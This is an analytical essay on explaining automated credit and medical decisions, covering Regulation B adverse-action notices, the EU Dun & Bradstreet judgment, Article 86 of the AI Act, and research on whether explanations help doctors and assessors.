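The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in US lending. Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issues under the Act, also requires lenders to explain refusals in an adverse-action notice. The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* gives a lender 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant the decision. A refusal must include either specific reasons or a statement that the applicant has 60 days to ask for them. Stating only that the applicant missed the qualifying score or did not meet the lender's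 internal standards is not enough.

The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on the rule, in effect requires faithfulness. The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal reason. If the age of a car counted against the applicant, the lender must list it, even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan. But the lender need not explain how a factor counted, so "length of residence" is acceptable in place of "too short a period of residence". The commentary sets no number of reasons, though it advises that more than four are unlikely to help.

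A US bank could therefore probably answer the applicant in the loan example with "income" and "debts". Both reasons are accurate, but the applicant wouldn't learn from them that cutting the debt to €10,000 would lead to approval.

The commentary describes two acceptable ways to select the reasons. Both look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below average, but one averages over all applicants and the other over those who only just passed. In the loan example, the average applicant has an income of €40,000 and a debt of €15,000. Suppose the averages for those who only just passed are €32,500 and €12,000.

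| Comparison group | Applicant's shortfall on income | Applicant's shortfall on debt |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Applicants who only just passed | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Income is the main reason in the first comparison and debt in the second. The notice can include both when there are only two factors, but with fifty, the choice of comparison group could determine which four the applicant hears about. Both methods compare the applicant with other people, so they come closer to explaining why the lender refused this applicant but approved the others than to explaining what the applicant would have to change.

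These methods suit a scoring system that gives each factor its own score. A lender that uses a neural network needs an attribution method to produce those scores. SHAP resembles one of the two approved methods when it uses all applicants as the comparison group. But Hwang and colleagues found that repeated SHAP runs can rank different features highest for the same refusal. Two notices about one decision could therefore give different principal reasons.

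The CFPB applied these rules to AI in two circulars. In the 2022 circular, summarised by the law firm Krieg DeVault, it told lenders that they must give the specific principal reasons even when they use complex algorithms. In the 2023 circular, it added that lenders may not pick reasons from the checklist in its sample forms if those are not the real reasons. It withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). They were among 67 documents it withdrew that day, according to NCLC (2025), a consumer-law publisher.

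The withdrawal did not change Regulation B, and the official commentary still contains the accuracy requirement. The CFPB did amend the regulation in 2026, effective 21 July, but none of the three changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) concerns the notices. The CFPB removed the "effects test", which concerns practices that disadvantage some groups without openly discriminating. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted special-purpose credit programmes.

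### The Dun & Bradstreet judgment

European law comes closer to requiring a contrastive answer. The Court of Justice of the European Union decided *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22) in 2025. The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her credit as too poor.

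The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people in CK's position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The company told her it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. It also gave her a score that suggested very good credit, although its actual profile of her had led to the refusal. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this information was inadequate, but the authorities in Vienna then declined to make the company provide more.

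An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought CK should receive her data, the formula, her value for each factor and the ranges of data that produce the same value. The expert also thought the company should list scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the explanation was true.

The Court of Justice, by contrast, held that people have a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied. A complex formula alone does not meet this standard, and neither does a detailed description of every step in the decision, so a bank could not comply by sending an applicant a log of every iteration its model ran.

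According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it "could in particular be appropriate" to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. A bank could do this by telling the loan applicant that the model would have approved the loan if their income had been the same and their debt had been €10,000.

The word "could" shows that the Court considers this one suitable form of explanation and does not require it in every case. The Court also does not specify in this passage which change the bank should describe. The bank could equally tell the applicant to earn €42,500, or choose a change that hides an embarrassing factor.

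Companies often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. The Court held that a company must then show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. This lets someone other than the company check the explanation, which CK could not have done without seeing the formula. The Court also rejected national rules, such as Austria's, that generally deny access when it would compromise a trade secret.

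### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right in CK's case covers decisions that a system makes without human involvement. Many banks have a clerk make the final decision after seeing a model's output. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that an organisation makes based on such output. It applies to most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, if the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide this right.

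Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) confirms that this general date stands. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which came into force on 27 July, postponed many of the Act's obligations for high-risk systems. Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists credit scoring among the uses postponed to 2 December 2027. However, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX.

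The right therefore appears to be in force already, but a bank could dispute this. The amendment postponed section 1 of Chapter III, which includes Article 6, the rule that classifies systems as high-risk. The bank could argue that no credit-scoring system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027, so Article 86 does not yet apply to any of them.

| Rule | Decisions it covers | What the person must receive | Must it say what would have changed the result? |
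|---|---|---|---|
| US Regulation B | Refusals of credit by a model or a person | The principal reasons | No |
| GDPR, after C-203/22 | Fully automated decisions with significant effects | The procedure and principles actually applied | Not in every case, but this may be a suitable form |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions based on most listed high-risk systems | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | The article does not mention it |

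### Doctors who see explanations

In medicine, the person who sees the explanation is usually a doctor deciding whether to follow the model. Hatherley and colleagues report an experiment by Julian Senoner and others in which radiologists looked for lung lesions in chest X-rays. Some saw only the output of a black-box model, while others also saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the model. Radiologists who had the maps were 4.7 percentage points more accurate, and they were more likely to follow the model when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong.

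One possible reason is that a saliency map makes a model's advice easy to check. A radiologist can look at the highlighted patch and judge whether it contains a lesion, much as people in the maze experiment could trace the suggested route.

Explanations are much less useful for detecting faults that the user does not expect. Adebayo and others, cited by Hatherley and colleagues, found that explanations may fail to reveal that a model relies on a spurious correlation. Suppose a model has learned to recognise a disease from a label that one hospital prints in the corner of its X-rays. A saliency map would highlight the corner, and a radiologist would probably notice. If the model instead relies on that hospital's X-rays being slightly brighter, the map might highlight the lungs and look reasonable.

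Another study they cite found that explanation methods produced reassuring results even for untrained models. Mor Vered and colleagues found that explanations did not reduce automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's advice without looking further, and sometimes increased it. Malin Eiband and colleagues found that explanations with no real content could produce about as much self-reported trust as genuine ones.

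Models that people can read directly do not necessarily solve this problem. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong, Hullman and Bertini, 2020) describes an experiment that varied how many features a model had and whether people could see its workings. Simpler and more transparent models did not necessarily help people predict what the models would do, and transparency sometimes made it harder to correct the models' mistakes.

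### Validation, interpretable models or explanations

These mixed results have led to a dispute about what hospitals should ask of a medical model.

Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues argue that clinical validation matters more than explanation. In their view, current explanation methods cannot reassure a doctor about an individual patient, so hospitals should look for thorough testing across different patient groups and places. Doctors already prescribe some drugs because trials have shown that they work, even though nobody fully understands how.

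The best reply is that validation doesn't resolve disagreements between a doctor and a model. If the model recommends surgery and the doctor would not operate, a validation study can show how often the model is right on average, but not which of them is right about this patient. Hatherley and colleagues call this the reconciliation problem, after the philosopher Maya Krishnan. The reply works only if an explanation would help settle the disagreement. The saliency maps in Senoner's experiment apparently did help, but an explanation that looks equally convincing for right and wrong outputs would help the doctor no more than the validation study does.

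Cynthia Rudin argues that people should not use black-box models for high-stakes decisions if they can use interpretable ones. She objects that a saliency map does "not explain anything except where the network is looking". The map could highlight the same patch for a diagnosis of cancer or of a harmless scar, so it does not explain why the model chose one diagnosis over the other. With an interpretable model, a doctor could follow the calculation.

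Hatherley and colleagues disagree with Rudin, pointing out that transparent models are sometimes less accurate on complex tasks. A patient may reasonably prefer a more accurate diagnosis to one whose reasoning is easier to follow. Hong and colleagues add that a transparent model can become too large to follow, such as a linear model with very many variables or a decision tree with very many branches. But the loss of accuracy varies, and Rudin disputes that there has to be one. A bank with a table of income, debts and payment history can train a transparent model and a black box, then compare them on past loans. If the transparent model does as well, the bank has little reason to prefer the black box.

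Hatherley and colleagues defend post-hoc explanations by comparing them with human explanations. Experts often give reasons that do not match how they reached a judgement, but their colleagues still find those reasons useful. Scientific models also help people understand the world, even though they are literally false in many respects. They cite an experiment by Xinru Wang and Ming Yin in which post-hoc explanations made users better at predicting how changes to the input would affect a model's output. Hatherley and colleagues recommend combining post-hoc explanations with facts about how the developers built and tested the system, and reducing over-reliance by, for example, making doctors wait 30 seconds before they see the model's advice.

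The comparison with human experts is the weakest part of this defence. A doctor who doubts a colleague's reason can ask further questions, and the colleague is responsible for the answer, but a saliency map can't be questioned or held responsible. The experimental evidence is stronger, but it shows only that explanations can help. Meta-analyses have found little or no average benefit.

The three positions conflict less than they seem to. Hatherley and colleagues themselves say that no single solution could deal with every problem black boxes cause. A hospital could require validation for every model, use an interpretable one where it is no less accurate, and add explanations to a black box only after testing whether they help its own doctors catch errors.

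#### What the patient needs to know

All three positions concern whether a doctor can trust the model, but Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2024), in *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*, argue that patients need justification. They imagine Alice, who has advanced cancer and wants to live another six months to see a grandchild born. An algorithm that maximises quality-adjusted life-years, a measure that combines length and quality of life, recommends palliative care over chemotherapy. In the example, studies show that the algorithm's recommendations lead to better outcomes on average than doctors' judgement.

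The algorithm may have predicted that chemotherapy would not keep Alice alive for six months, or that it would but would cause severe suffering. In the first case palliative care is probably right for her, but in the second she might prefer chemotherapy. Validation does not show which prediction the algorithm made, only that it is good at maximising something Alice may not care about most. Seeing how the algorithm weighted her test results would not help much either.

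A contrastive explanation could help Alice if it covered the outcomes she needs to know about, as in "Palliative care rather than chemotherapy, because chemotherapy would probably give you only two more months." "The model would have recommended chemotherapy if your kidney function were better" may be equally faithful but is much less useful for her decision. Muralidharan and colleagues propose a system that would make such value judgements explicit, but it is hypothetical, so there is no evidence yet that patients would find it useful.

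### What practitioners ask for

Surveys and interviews mostly record the needs of people who build or use AI at work. Hong and colleagues interviewed 22 people, 17 of them data scientists or machine learning engineers, from 20 companies in fields that included banking, healthcare and transport. They described three roles: model builders, who develop a model; model breakers, who know the subject and check whether the model behaves sensibly; and model consumers, who use its output or are affected by its decisions.

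The people Hong and colleagues interviewed treated explanation as something people negotiate, from the first plans for a model until after its release. They wanted explanations to help colleagues in different roles trust one another, as well as to understand the model. In most experiments, by contrast, one person considers an explanation alone. The researchers recruited acquaintances who had dealt with interpretability problems and asked them to suggest others, so the interviews are weak evidence of how common such problems are.

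Liao and colleagues' question bank is more specific about what people want to know, but the designers and user-experience staff they interviewed were partly speaking for their users.

#### Goodwill payments at BMW

Car makers sometimes pay for repairs after the warranty has ended, to keep customers loyal. In *Stakeholder-centric explanations for black-box decisions*, Haas, Hegestweiler and colleagues (2024) added explanations to a boosted-tree model that recommends how much of the cost BMW should pay, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10. Fixed rules had automatically settled about half of 688,879 past requests, and human assessors had decided the rest.

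In a first survey of 36 staff in one national market, the median answer was "agree" that counterfactuals, rules, typical examples and overall feature rankings would be useful. Feature scores for the individual decision did slightly better, with a median of "strongly agree" among model builders and breakers.

In a second survey, Haas and colleagues showed 23 staff four ways of presenting SHAP scores. About half of the choices went to a text that grouped the reasons for and against a payment and compared the model's recommendation with the amount the car dealer had requested. It was the only option that named a foil; the others were a plain list and two kinds of chart.

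However, the SHAP scores behind the text do not measure that contrast. Suppose a dealer requests 100%, the model recommends 60%, and its average recommendation is 40%. The scores add up to +20 points, the difference between this recommendation and the average. An assessor will want to know why the recommendation is 40 points below the request. The reasons against payment partly answer this, but a feature that lowers the payment for nearly every car could have a score close to zero and still be the main reason BMW will not pay in full.

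The median participant agreed that the explanation increased their trust, would lead them to follow the recommendation and would help them work faster. None of these statements is about whether people would notice a bad recommendation. A statistical test found no significant differences between the groups, and Haas and colleagues conclude from this that all the groups agreed. With only six builders and six breakers, the test could easily have missed a real difference.

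Haas and colleagues made tiny changes to figures such as mileage and repair costs in 100 cases. The recommendation changed in at most one case, and the top two features in at most four. But the top five features changed in 47 cases when labour costs were altered and in 53 when parts costs were. A notice listing two reasons would therefore have been fairly stable, while one listing five might have given nearly identical customers different explanations for the same decision.

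#### What affected people ask for

No BMW customers took part in either survey. This research mostly leaves out the people whom models make decisions about, though they know most about what that is like. The CK case gives some indication of what they might want. The Vienna court asked whether CK was entitled to know which data the company had used, where its factors came from, how each factor had influenced her rating, and why she had received that rating rather than another. It also asked whether she had to be able to check that the answers were true. She had good reason to want this, since the company had already given her information that conflicted with its decision.

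### Who asks about iterations

Neither Liao and colleagues' question bank nor the BMW surveys covered the number of iterations behind a decision. Regulation B comes closest to addressing when a decision was made. If a lender uses a scoring system followed by a human review, the notice must give reasons from the stage that the applicant failed. If the score fell into a grey area and the reviewer then refused the application, the notice must give reasons from both stages. The rule covers stages of a lender's procedure, though, and does not require the lender to look for a decision iteration inside a model.

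Engineers ask about iterations because they use computing time and memory. BMW's model uses 26 features, so exact Shapley values would require evaluating about 67 million feature coalitions. The engineers instead limited KernelSHAP to 3,000 runs of the model per explanation. These runs, which explain the decision but play no part in making it, took up to 25 seconds and about 10 gigabytes of memory per explanation. The delay was acceptable because assessors usually look at a request some time after it arrives.

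An assessor would want to know whether 3,000 is high enough for the scores to be accurate, but has no other obvious use for the number. Similarly, a loan applicant would want to know whether one more loop would have changed the refusal to an approval, even if they never ask how many loops the model ran.

### Why records of real use can mislead

A bank with a working system could try to learn from its own records whether explanations help, but this is hard because nobody assigned the explanations at random. Suppose clerks choose when to open an explanation, and they open one for 80 of 100 hard cases but only 20 of 100 easy ones, and that doing so raises their accuracy by 5 percentage points in both kinds of case.

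| | Explanation opened | Explanation not opened |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in hard cases | 65% | 60% |
| Accuracy in easy cases | 95% | 90% |
| Accuracy in all cases | 71% | 84% |

The overall figures make the explanation look harmful, because the clerks used it mostly when they were already likely to be wrong. The bank could correct for this if it had recorded which cases were hard, but it may have no good measure of difficulty. Comparing hospitals leads to the same problem, because a hospital that buys a system with explanations may also have more staff, newer equipment or healthier patients.

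Outcomes are often missing as well. A bank finds out whether approved applicants repay, but not whether those it refused would have. If its model wrongly refuses a whole group of reliable borrowers, its repayment records will still look excellent. Haas and colleagues describe a similar problem with goodwill payments. BMW can see how a customer behaves after receiving 50% of a repair bill but not how the same customer would have behaved after receiving 80%, so nobody can be sure which payment was correct. The model learned from assessors' past decisions, so high agreement with those decisions shows only that it imitates the assessors well.

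Complaints are an equally poor measure of whether legal explanations work. In a dispute over a contract worth €10 a month, CK waited more than five years between an Austrian court's ruling in her favour and the Court of Justice's judgment. Few people would persist that long, so a company may receive no complaints because its explanations are good or because they discourage people from complaining.

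Companies could get better evidence by randomizing how they explain decisions. BMW has no legal duty to explain goodwill decisions, so it could show explanations for a random half of requests and have senior assessors review both halves without knowing which requests had explanations. A US lender must give reasons to everyone it refuses, but Regulation B lets it choose how to select them. It could randomly assign refused applicants to receive reasons based on a comparison with either all applicants or those who only just passed. It could then check which group succeeded more often on reapplying.
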